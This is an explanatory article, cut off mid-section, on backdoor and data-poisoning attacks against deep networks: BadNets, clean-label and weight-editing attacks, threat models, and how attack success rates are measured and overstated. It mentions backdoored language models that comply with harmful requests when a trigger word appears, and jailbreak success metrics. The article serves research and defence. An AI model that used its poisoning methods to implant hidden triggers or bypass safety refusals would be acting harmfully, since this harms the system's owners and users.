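# Near-perfect success rates of backdoor attacks on deep networks and what they imply for real systems

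## What a backdoor attack is

A backdoor attack gives a machine-learning model a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses or a phrase in a text. The model works as its owner expects on other inputs, but gives the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. For a classifier, that output is a target label, such as "speed limit" or the name of one employee. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations on deep neural networks to 2017. Researchers have since built backdoors into models for images, speech, text and malware detection. They often report an attack success rate close to 100%, meaning that nearly all test inputs with the trigger get the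 attacker's output.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A neural network that classifies images is a long formula with up to millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an image's pixel values through successive layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. A developer trains the network on a large set of labelled images. For each image, the training algorithm computes a penalty, called the loss, which is large when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole set many times. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on images not used in training.

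The training procedure does not check whether the labels are true. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this in *BadNets*, using a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs). Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, placed at the bottom of the sign. They copied some of the training images, digitally pasted the square onto the signs, and scaled it to the size of each sign. They then changed the label on the altered stop signs from "stop" to "speed limit". These altered copies are called poisoned examples. The researchers mixed them with the clean images and trained a standard sign-detection network without changing its architecture. Once the network is in use, an attacker only has to put a yellow square on a stop sign.

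The training algorithm treats clean and poisoned examples alike. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Guo and colleagues, it looks for the weights θ that make one total as small as possible:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j\big)\Big]$$

Here *L* is the loss, *f* the network's output, *x* an image and *y* its label; the tilde marks the attacker's images and labels. To make both the clean and poisoned sums small, the network must tell stop signs from speed-limit signs in clean images and let the yellow square override the sign in poisoned ones, which a large network can do.

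The network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly, averaged over the three classes, and the network with the yellow-square backdoor classified 89.3% correctly. A customer who checked only that average would have noticed little. The backdoored network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. With two other triggers, small pictures of a bomb and of a flower, the rates were 94.2% and 93.7%. The averages hide a larger drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% in the one with the bomb backdoor.

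Gu and colleagues also trained a network to mislabel any sign with the yellow square, and it classified only 1.3% of such signs correctly. But a sticker also makes a sign harder to recognise, and the network without a backdoor classified 82.0% of these signs correctly, compared with 90.0% of signs without the square. Some errors on triggered inputs would therefore happen without a backdoor. For an attack with a target label, the way to separate these errors from the backdoor's effect is to measure the baseline rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that a model without a backdoor also assigns to the target.

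*BadNets* includes one real-world test, which used a single photograph and no vehicle. The researchers stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a much more limited attacker, an insider on the team collecting photographs for a face-recognition system who could add a few pictures but knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Their dataset held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They pasted the same purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labelled all of them as one target person. After training, the system identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the target with a probability above 0.85. When the attacker wanted the system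 to accept only one particular face photo and slight variations of it, five poisoned examples were enough.

### Adversarial examples, sabotage and malicious code

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to exploit an existing weakness in an honestly trained model and make it give a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor there deliberately. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with adversarial glasses, but they needed a specially made pair for each wearer. In the backdoor attack by Chen and colleagues, the glasses can be an ordinary commercial pair, and anyone who knows which pair it is can use it.

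Other attackers poison training data to make a model worse. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared this kind of sabotage with a backdoor on images of handwritten digits. Giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, from 90.05% to 83.0%. When they instead stamped a small white square on 20% of the images and labelled them all "0", accuracy on clean digits stayed at 89.8%, but the model classified 98.84% of test digits with the square as "0". An owner who monitors ordinary accuracy can therefore catch the sabotage but will probably miss the backdoor. The backdoor succeeded at least 96.67% of the time on all three model types tested, none of which was a deep network, so high success rates are not unique to deep learning. Attackers can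 also use targeted poisoning without a trigger to change the model's answers for a few inputs chosen in advance.

In ordinary software, a backdoor is a piece of code, such as a routine that lets in anyone with a secret password. A model file can also contain such code, which runs when somebody loads the file. The backdoors that *BadNets* introduced consist only of weights, the same kind of numbers the model uses for its legitimate task, and leave the architecture unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that scanning model files for vulnerabilities helps against some supply-chain risks, but that finding a backdoor in the weights requires new methods.

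### Three routes in

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) list three ways to introduce a backdoor: poisoning the training data, modifying the training procedure, and directly manipulating the weights. Each method requires different things of the attacker. A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, controls and wants. Success rates obtained under different threat models are hard to compare.

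In a **data poisoning** attack, the attacker controls some of the training examples, and the victim trains the model. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers for image classifiers, describes this as the most common setup. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), an outsider can place altered files on the web and wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up, or send them directly to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

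The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned. An attacker who alters 500 images in a training set of 50,000 has a poisoning rate of 1%. For the 57 sunglasses pictures, the rate is about 0.01%. But 57 is not so small compared with the number of photographs of a single person, which averages about 470 in the face dataset. Guo and colleagues account for this by defining a separate ratio for each class.

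It also matters whether the attacker controls the labels. The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the training set visibly contains stop signs labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) requires. The attacker might, for example, put the trigger only on images that belong to the target class. This suits situations where someone else does the labelling, such as when antivirus software labels the files that people submit to a malware database. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the ordinary content of the image already accounts for the label, so learning the trigger does less to reduce the training error. According to NIST, they typically need more poisoned examples.

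**Malicious training.** Training a large network is expensive, and many developers pay someone else to do it. In the main scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the customer specifies the architecture and supplies the data, and the contractor returns the trained weights. The customer accepts them if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. A dishonest contractor controls everything except that test set. Besides adding poisoned examples, the contractor can change the learning rate or write a special loss function that makes the backdoor easier to implant. Someone else can gain similar power by tampering with the training software or the outside libraries it uses.

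An attacker who can edit a finished model's numerical weights can plant a backdoor without any training data, but needs some way to get the altered copy to a user. DFBA, one of the attacks compared by Tajalli and colleagues, modifies a single channel (one of the parallel filters in a layer) in each layer and poisons no examples. In federated learning, where several parties train a model jointly and share only updates or intermediate outputs, a dishonest participant can carry out a related attack by sending manipulated updates.

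Many users fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, which means training it further on their own data, so a backdoor may have to survive training that the attacker does not control. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the yellow square. A Swedish network built from a clean US network scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the square. The backdoor still reduced accuracy, but its effect was much weaker than in the original network. To strengthen it, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20 before retraining. Accuracy then dropped to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

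However the attacker plants the backdoor, the trigger must still appear in a later input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. An attacker who edits the model's weights, however, doesn't need to control the training data.

### The usual test datasets

Most of the published success rates for images come from a few public datasets:

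- MNIST: greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size in 100 classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet: photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.
- Imagenette: ten easily distinguished classes taken from ImageNet, at a higher resolution.
- ImageNet: a large photograph collection whose standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

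They vary considerably in difficulty. When Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet18, a common and fairly small network, without a backdoor, its clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger) was 94.7% on CIFAR-10, 87.7% on Imagenette, 73.3% on CIFAR-100 and 59.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. MNIST is easier still. Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, after checking that this corner was dark in all the clean images. For every pairing of a true digit and a target digit, their network gave the target label to at least 99.9% of triggered digits.

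### From success rate to threat

Researchers often conclude from figures like these that the attacks are dangerous. Chen and colleagues report a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned examples, and conclude that such attacks "pose real threats to a learning system". Their conclusion has some further support, because they assumed a weak attacker and tried the attack with physical objects. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) examines an attack on software that checks whether a camera is pointed at a live face, and infers from experiments on two research datasets that the attack "can be a realistic threat". The amount of testing behind the success rates also varies widely. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by a language model, a nearly perfect rate is based on ten trials per scenario.

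The claim that backdoor attacks seriously threaten systems in use rests on their near-perfect success rates. Researchers usually measure these rates on a model that already contains the backdoor, using inputs to which they have added the trigger themselves. An attacker outside the laboratory has to get the poisoned data or altered weights into somebody else's system, hope that the backdoor survives whatever the owner does to the model next, and then place the trigger in front of the camera or in the text in a form the model still responds to. In its taxonomy, NIST calls backdoors an important attack vector but describes poisoning attacks in general as difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs control over the training process.

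## How attack success rate is calculated

Most papers on backdoors use some version of the definition in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, which makes the attack success rate (ASR) a conditional probability:

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}\;\big|\;y\neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its true label, and *D* is the whole population of inputs on which the model might run. *T* adds the trigger, for example by pasting a yellow square onto a stop sign, and *f* is the model after training on the poisoned data. The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula covers only inputs outside the target class. Because nobody can test the whole population, researchers take inputs that were not in the training data, remove those in the target class, add the trigger to the rest, and report the share that the model assigns to the target.

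The trigger in *T* can differ from the one in the poisoned examples. An attacker may want a faint trigger in the training data, which somebody might inspect, and a stronger one after training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* therefore includes tests of a full-strength trigger on models trained with a faint one. Of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared, three use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. The success rates of those three apply only if the attacker can use the stronger trigger without being caught.

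Attack success rate (ASR) means little without clean accuracy. A model that answers "ship" for every image has an ASR of 100% for the target "ship", but it is useless as a classifier. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests unless a rare trigger word appeared. GPT-2 had the highest ASR, 95.2%, and TinyLlama the lowest, 85.7%. Clean accuracy, the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model still refused, was 78.9% for GPT-2 and 98.7% for TinyLlama. Since GPT-2 complied with about a fifth of the harmful requests that had no trigger, it probably would have complied with some of the triggered requests anyway.

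Many papers omit clean accuracy. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Clean accuracy matters for evaluating defences too, because a defence can reduce ASR to zero by ruining the model.

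### Inputs that already belong to the target class

Some papers drop the condition that the true label must differ from the target, which can inflate the ASR. For example, the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose the target is "ship", and a model without a backdoor ignores the trigger and classifies every image correctly. It labels none of the 9,000 triggered images of other classes as ships, so its ASR is 0%. If the researcher leaves the 1,000 ship images in the test, the model correctly labels them "ship" and each one counts as a success, so its ASR becomes 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.

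| Share of non-ship images that the trigger turns into "ship" | ASR without the real ships | ASR with the real ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no backdoor) | 0 of 9,000 = 0% | 1,000 of 10,000 = 10% |
| 50% | 4,500 of 9,000 = 50% | 5,500 of 10,000 = 55% |
| 99% | 8,910 of 9,000 = 99% | 9,910 of 10,000 = 99.1% |

If the target class makes up a share *r* of the test set and the model still classifies its members correctly, the second method gives *r* + (1 − *r*) × ASR. This exceeds the ASR by at most one percentage point with 100 equally sized classes, but by up to 50 points with two.

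In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) include target-class inputs when calculating ASR so that the denominator stays the same whichever class is the target. They note that this makes little difference when ASR is close to 100%. In the table, the difference is also small at high ASR, but it is largest when an attack fails or a defence works. If a defence cuts ASR to 10% on CIFAR-10, the attack may still work on some inputs, or the 10% may come entirely from images that already belong to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also defines ASR without excluding the target class.

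*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) contains a real example of the 10% floor. The researchers trained face-recognition models on photographs of ten volunteers, using objects such as sunglasses as triggers. For the models without a backdoor, which recognised 99–100% of faces correctly, they reported an ASR of 10%, averaged over all ten people as targets. A model gives each photograph exactly one of the ten names, so on a fixed set of photographs this average is 10% for any model without a backdoor, regardless of its accuracy.

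Readers can sometimes infer from a failed attack's score whether the calculation included images from the target class. In the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, one attack scored 0.565% on Imagenette, which has ten classes. A failed attack would have scored about 10% if the target class had been included, so they almost certainly excluded it.

### The baseline rate

Leaving out images from the target class does not bring the baseline rate to zero, because models make mistakes. The ResNet18 that Tajalli and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images misclassified 5.3% of them. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.6% of images from other classes would land in any particular target class. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so every error on a non-target input counts as a success for the attacker. A two-class model that is 90% accurate on such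 inputs has a baseline rate of 10%, not counting any errors the trigger adds by making inputs harder to classify.

Some triggers make the input much harder to classify. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested attacks on text classifiers in which the trigger is a style. The attacker has a program rewrite the whole sentence as, say, poetry or Bible verse. The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on clean and once on poisoned data, and gave both versions the same triggered sentences. These are some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model:

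| Task | Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Inserted trigger (BadNets) | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Poetry style | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Hate speech or not | Song-lyric style | 90.75% | 90.93% | 0.18 |

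The song-lyric attack has an ASR above 90%, but the backdoor contributes almost nothing to it, because rewriting the sentences the same way works about as well on a model without a backdoor. Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high success rates on such models. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data (they put 21.1% of the poetry-style test sentences in this group), and it can change the meaning so that the target label becomes correct.

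These reasons probably don't explain everything, because a clean model that gives the wrong answer on 79% of two-class inputs is doing much worse than guessing. Shen and colleagues define ASR without excluding sentences that already belong to the target class, and in a balanced two-class test set those sentences alone could add up to 50 percentage points. Whatever the cause, it affects both the clean and the backdoored model, and only comparing the two reveals it.

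They propose reporting the difference between the backdoored model's rate and the clean model's rate. But when the clean model's rate is already high, the difference can only be small. The poetry backdoor added 13.9 points of a possible 20.55, so it captured about two thirds of the inputs that the clean model had not already assigned to the target. The song-lyric backdoor captured about 2% of such inputs. Reporting both rates lets the reader calculate both the difference and the share captured.

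Tajalli and colleagues report no ASR for their models without a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues report it only for such models with a defence applied. This omission matters little for a small patch on a ten-class problem, where the baseline is probably below 1%. But when a trigger alters the whole input, the alteration itself can cause most of the measured success, and readers can't see this without the baseline.

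### Rules for counting a success

In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) used the most generous counting rule. They sent each test image up to 5,000 times and counted a success if any answer was the target label, which gave an ASR of almost 100%. Their attack has no trigger and relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. The model gives the target label whenever one particular neuron is off. The attacker leaves dropout running after training at a rate of 0.1%, so a single query has about one chance in a thousand of activating the backdoor.

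If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.001, this gives 39% for 500 queries, 78% for 1,500 and 92% for 2,500. Salem and colleagues report about 46%, 80% and 92% on CIFAR-10. The fit is closer assuming they kept the target class in the test, which gives 45%, 80% and 93%. The same model thus has an ASR of about 0.1% if the attacker gets one query and nearly 100% if the attacker gets 5,000.

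*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. One study reported a success rate of 89% for a method that generated 392 responses per request and kept the most promising, and 31% for a method that generated a single response. But a method that works only 1% of the time on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers in this field often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

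Researchers also have to choose when to measure ASR. Federated learning runs over many rounds, and ASR can rise and fall between them, so some researchers also report measures of stability. Suppose an attack's ASR peaks at 95% in round 40 but is 30% in the last round. A paper that reports the best round will give 95%, even though the finished model has an ASR of 30%. The best round is the relevant one only if the attacker can choose when training stops or can use the model during training.

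Results also vary between training runs, because each run starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Abad and colleagues repeated one attack on CIFAR-100 ten times against each of a range of defences. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half, so they recommend reporting the spread as well as the mean. A mean of 50% could come from ten backdoors that each work half the time, or from five that always work and five that never do. The difference would matter greatly to an attacker who gets only one chance to poison a training set.

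Attacks also differ in the inputs they are supposed to affect. Popovic and colleagues distinguish three designs:

- **All-to-one:** the trigger sends inputs from every class to the same target.
- **All-to-all:** each class has its own target, for example the next class in the list.
- **One-to-one:** the trigger sends inputs from one source class to one target, as when a stop sign becomes a speed-limit sign.

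For a one-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, the right denominator is the 1,000 test images of the source class. Over all 9,000 non-target images, a perfect attack would score only 11%. An average can also overstate success. An all-to-one attack with an ASR of 90% might work on every image from eight classes but on only 10% of those from the ninth. If the ninth class were stop signs, an attacker who needed stop signs to be misclassified would mostly fail.

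Checking success is easy when the output is a label. When a model writes text, a person or another program usually has to judge whether the output is what the attacker wanted (some attacks aim only to degrade the text, and researchers then use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is). Judges make mistakes. If the true rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

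$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems.

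### What 300 successes in 300 trials establish

Suppose an attack succeeds in all of 300 independent trials. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 100%, but the true rate could be lower. If it were 99%, the attack would still succeed in all 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and lower rates would make this even less likely. The result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a true ASR of at least about 99%.

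More generally, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 0.05, where *q* is the failure rate, gives *q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. The approximation is less accurate for small samples, so it is better to solve the equation exactly in those cases. With ten trials per scenario, as in *Silent Sabotage*, even ten successes are compatible with a true ASR as low as 74%.

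Standard image datasets are large enough to make sampling error negligible for a single trained model. If all 9,000 trials succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03% at 95% confidence. But estimating how often poisoning produces a working backdoor requires counting training runs. If three out of three runs succeed, the true share of successful runs could still be as low as 37% at the same confidence level.

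The rule also requires independent trials conducted under the conditions of interest. Wenger and colleagues took 2,670 photographs with triggers, but of only ten people. Hundreds of successes on those photographs provide little evidence about variation between people, because pictures of the same face are similar. Trials on digital images don't measure how the trigger performs in rain or under a different camera, however many are run.

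### From success rate to the chance of harm

An ASR measured in an experiment is conditional on the backdoor and trigger already being in place, as well as on the condition after the vertical bar. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* generally assumes an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training procedure and can get data similar to the victim's. The paper calls this realistic because developers tend to reuse standard architectures and most kinds of input have public datasets, but it also tests a weaker attacker. Wenger and colleagues point out that tests with digital triggers assume access to the system's image processing while it is running, which they consider a rather strong assumption.

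Makhlouf and colleagues divide a backdoor attack into an injection phase and an activation phase. Dividing it further gives a chain in which each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{access})\times P(\text{implanting})\times P(\text{survival})\times P(\text{presenting})\times\text{ASR}\times P(\text{consequence})$$

The values below are purely illustrative and do not describe any real system.

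| Step | What has to happen | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker gets poisoned data or altered weights into the victim's supply chain | 0.10 |
| Implanting | The resulting model contains a working backdoor | 0.80 |
| Survival | The backdoor remains after further training, compression or a defence | 0.50 |
| Presenting | The trigger reaches the model in a usable form | 0.50 |
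| ASR | The model gives the target output | 0.99 |
| Consequence | The wrong output causes harm before a person or another system corrects it | 0.50 |

Multiplying an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.99 by a 0.01 chance of gaining the necessary access gives 0.0099, or about 1%. Raising the ASR to 1 would increase this product by only 0.0001, while halving the chance of access would halve it. Two attacks with near-perfect ASRs can therefore pose very different threats, and an attack with a lower ASR can be more dangerous if it needs less access.

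The probabilities must be conditional, because the steps are related. An attacker who controls the training code is more likely to implant a backdoor than one who uploads a few pictures to the web, and probably more likely to make it survive. Multiplying average figures from unrelated attacks would give a meaningless result. The calculation should also count each loss only once. If fine-tuning weakens a backdoor without removing it, the chain should use the ASR measured after fine-tuning, and the "survival" probability should not be reduced for the same weakening.

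A backdoor with a low ASR can still be a threat if the attacker can retry, because one success may be enough. At 5% per attempt, 60 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Using 0.95 instead of 0.99 in the illustrative product still gives about 0.95%. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, add that an attacker can deliberately accept a low ASR because it makes the backdoor harder to detect.

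How much retrying helps depends on the system. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so the attacker has to change something, such as the angle of the face or the position of the sticker, and similar attempts may fail for the same reason. A door scanner might lock the attacker out after three failed scans. With a sticker on a stop sign, the attacker gets a new try with every passing car that uses the backdoored model, provided they don't care which car misreads the sign.

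Retrying at the last stage doesn't improve an attacker's chance of gaining access, but a single attempt at access can target many victims. Suppose 1,000 developers use the same public dataset, and the attacker has the same 10% chance of poisoning it. If the later steps are independent across developers, the expected number of harmful outcomes is about ten. That average combines a 90% chance of no harm with a 10% chance of about 99 incidents.

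## Success rates on image classifiers

In October 2026 Tajalli and colleagues compared ten backdoor attacks under common training conditions. They mainly studied the traces each attack leaves in the images and the model, but they also published the attack success rate (ASR) of every model, including those in which the attack failed. This makes the study a useful check on papers that test one new attack at settings its inventors chose.

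They trained ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Every trigger was meant to make the model classify images from all other classes as the dataset's first class. Nine of the ten attacks use poisoned examples, and the researchers ran each at two poisoning rates, normally 5% and 0.3% (2,500 and 150 images on CIFAR-10). The tenth, DFBA, edits the weights of a finished model. This gave 76 backdoored models in total.

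A few attacks did not use these two poisoning rates. WaNet and BppAttack used 2% instead of 0.3% on CIFAR-10. Narcissus and Grond can poison only the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet, so the higher of their two rates was 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The table gives the ASR in per cent, at the higher rate and then at the lower one.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
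|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | Data | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.97 / 94.0 | 100 / 86.7 |
| Blend | Second image mixed into the picture | Data | 99.8 / 94.8 | 99.7 / 88.6 | 99.4 / 84.2 | 98.9 / 73.5 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | Data | 30.1 / 92.2 | 66.7 / 3.0 | 41.6 / 0.3 | 20.2 / 0.6 |
| Adap-Blend | Second image mixed into the picture | Data | 53.9 / 87.9 | 90.6 / 82.0 | 96.4 / 81.6 | 94.9 / 54.4 |
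| Narcissus | Calculated pattern, correct labels | Data | 100 / 98.9 | 70.9 / 33.1 | 98.8 / 99.0 | 86.1 / 13.6 |
| Grond | Calculated pattern, correct labels | Training | 92.9 / 76.6 | 58.7 / 43.5 | 76.3 / 74.3 | 60.2 / 1.8 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Training | 98.5 / 95.3 | 99.8 / 91.7 | 99.9 / 87.9 | 97.2 / 61.0 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | Training | 99.8 / 69.5 | 99.9 / 88.0 | 98.4 / 4.7 | 73.6 / 1.0 |
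| DFST | Style filter | Training | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.5 / 99.7 |
| DFBA | Small patch | Finished model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, BadNets reached attack success rates of 99.97% to 100% on all four datasets, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a backdoor-free model's. Blend did almost as well. WaNet's 99.8% on CIFAR-100 is less impressive, because clean accuracy fell from 73.3% to 66.8%.

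### With fewer poisoned images

At a 0.3% poisoning rate, BadNets still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on CIFAR-10 but only 86.7% on Imagenette. Dataset size may be part of the reason. Imagenette has about 9,500 training images, so 0.3% is only about 28 images, compared with 150 on CIFAR-10. But the number of poisoned images can't be the whole explanation, because the same rate gives 300 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR was 94.0%, lower than on either CIFAR dataset.

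*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested a clean-label attack on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. The attack succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisoned images among 20,000, 30% with 300 among 30,000, 68% with 400 among 40,000 and 92% with 500 among 50,000. The same poisoning rate can therefore produce very different success rates on datasets of different sizes.

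*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) independently checks the low-rate results for CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 100 images, BadNets had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.9% over five runs on ResNet18, and Blend averaged 89.7%. The ASR of BadNets fell to 93.6% when the researchers made the poisoning harder to detect by choosing images that were hard for a clean model to distinguish from the target class.

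BppAttack depends much more on the poisoning rate. Its trigger reduces the number of colour levels in the picture, and even the most affected pixel typically changes by only about 2% of the full brightness range, compared with over 70% for the BadNets patch. Tajalli and colleagues note that networks have difficulty learning such faint triggers from few examples, so they raised the lower poisoning rate to 2% for BppAttack and WaNet on CIFAR-10. At that rate, BppAttack still had a success rate of only 69.5%.

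On Imagenette at 0.3%, BppAttack's ASR was 1.0%. A clean ResNet18 would have a baseline rate of about 1.4% there if its errors were spread evenly across classes, so this model probably has no working backdoor. The ASR on Tiny-ImageNet was also very low, at 4.7%, but the same calculation gives a baseline of only about 0.2% with 200 classes, so that network seems to have learned the trigger weakly.

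DFST, by contrast, succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at both rates on every dataset. Its style filter conspicuously changes the whole image, and the attacker also controls the training.

### Attacks that keep the labels correct

Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks, in which the ordinary content of each poisoned image already matches its label. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that adding an arbitrary trigger to target-class images was ineffective on CIFAR-10 unless they poisoned a very large share of the class, such as 70%.

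The Narcissus attack uses a trigger calculated to resemble the features that a model associates with the target class, which makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger. With 0.05% of Tiny-ImageNet poisoned, Narcissus had an attack success rate of 85.81%, while earlier clean-label attacks reached only 1.72% at the same poisoning rate.

*Silent Killer* (2023) explains why a calculated trigger can still fail. If the ordinary features are easy to learn, the network may rely on those instead of the trigger, and the attacker can't be sure which will happen. The researchers also adjusted the poisoned images to push the weights in the desired direction during training, which raised the success rate of their clean-label attack on MNIST from 78.72% to 97.03%. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally succeed less often than attacks that change labels,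 even with more poisoned examples.

The results of Tajalli and colleagues only partly fit this description. Narcissus reached a 98.9% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, better than Blend. But on CIFAR-100 it reached 70.9% at the higher poisoning rate and 33.1% at the lower one, and on Imagenette it reached only 13.6% at the lower rate.

For these attacks, poisoning 0.3% of the whole dataset means poisoning 3% of the target class on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny-ImageNet. The 70.9% success rate on CIFAR-100 required altering 70% of the target class.

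Narcissus may have done so well on Tiny-ImageNet because its trigger was stronger there. In test images, the most affected pixel changed by an average of 59% of the brightness range, compared with about 19% on the other three datasets. Grond's trigger was also about twice as strong on Tiny-ImageNet as elsewhere. Differences between datasets in this study can therefore reflect the attack's settings as well as the images.

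Grond's ASR never exceeded 92.9% in the main comparison, although its attacker controls the training. The method uses that control to keep individual channels from reacting too strongly to the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find in the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced Grond, includes a dirty-label version with the same trigger and target. That version had a higher ASR on CIFAR-10 but was easier for defences to remove. This suggests that keeping the labels correct lowers Grond's ASR.

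### When more poison lowers the success rate

Adap-Patch succeeded on 92.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with 0.3% of the data poisoned, but on only 30.1% with 5% poisoned. Adap-Blend's success rate fell from 87.9% to 53.9%. These drops are probably due to the way the attacks avoid detection.

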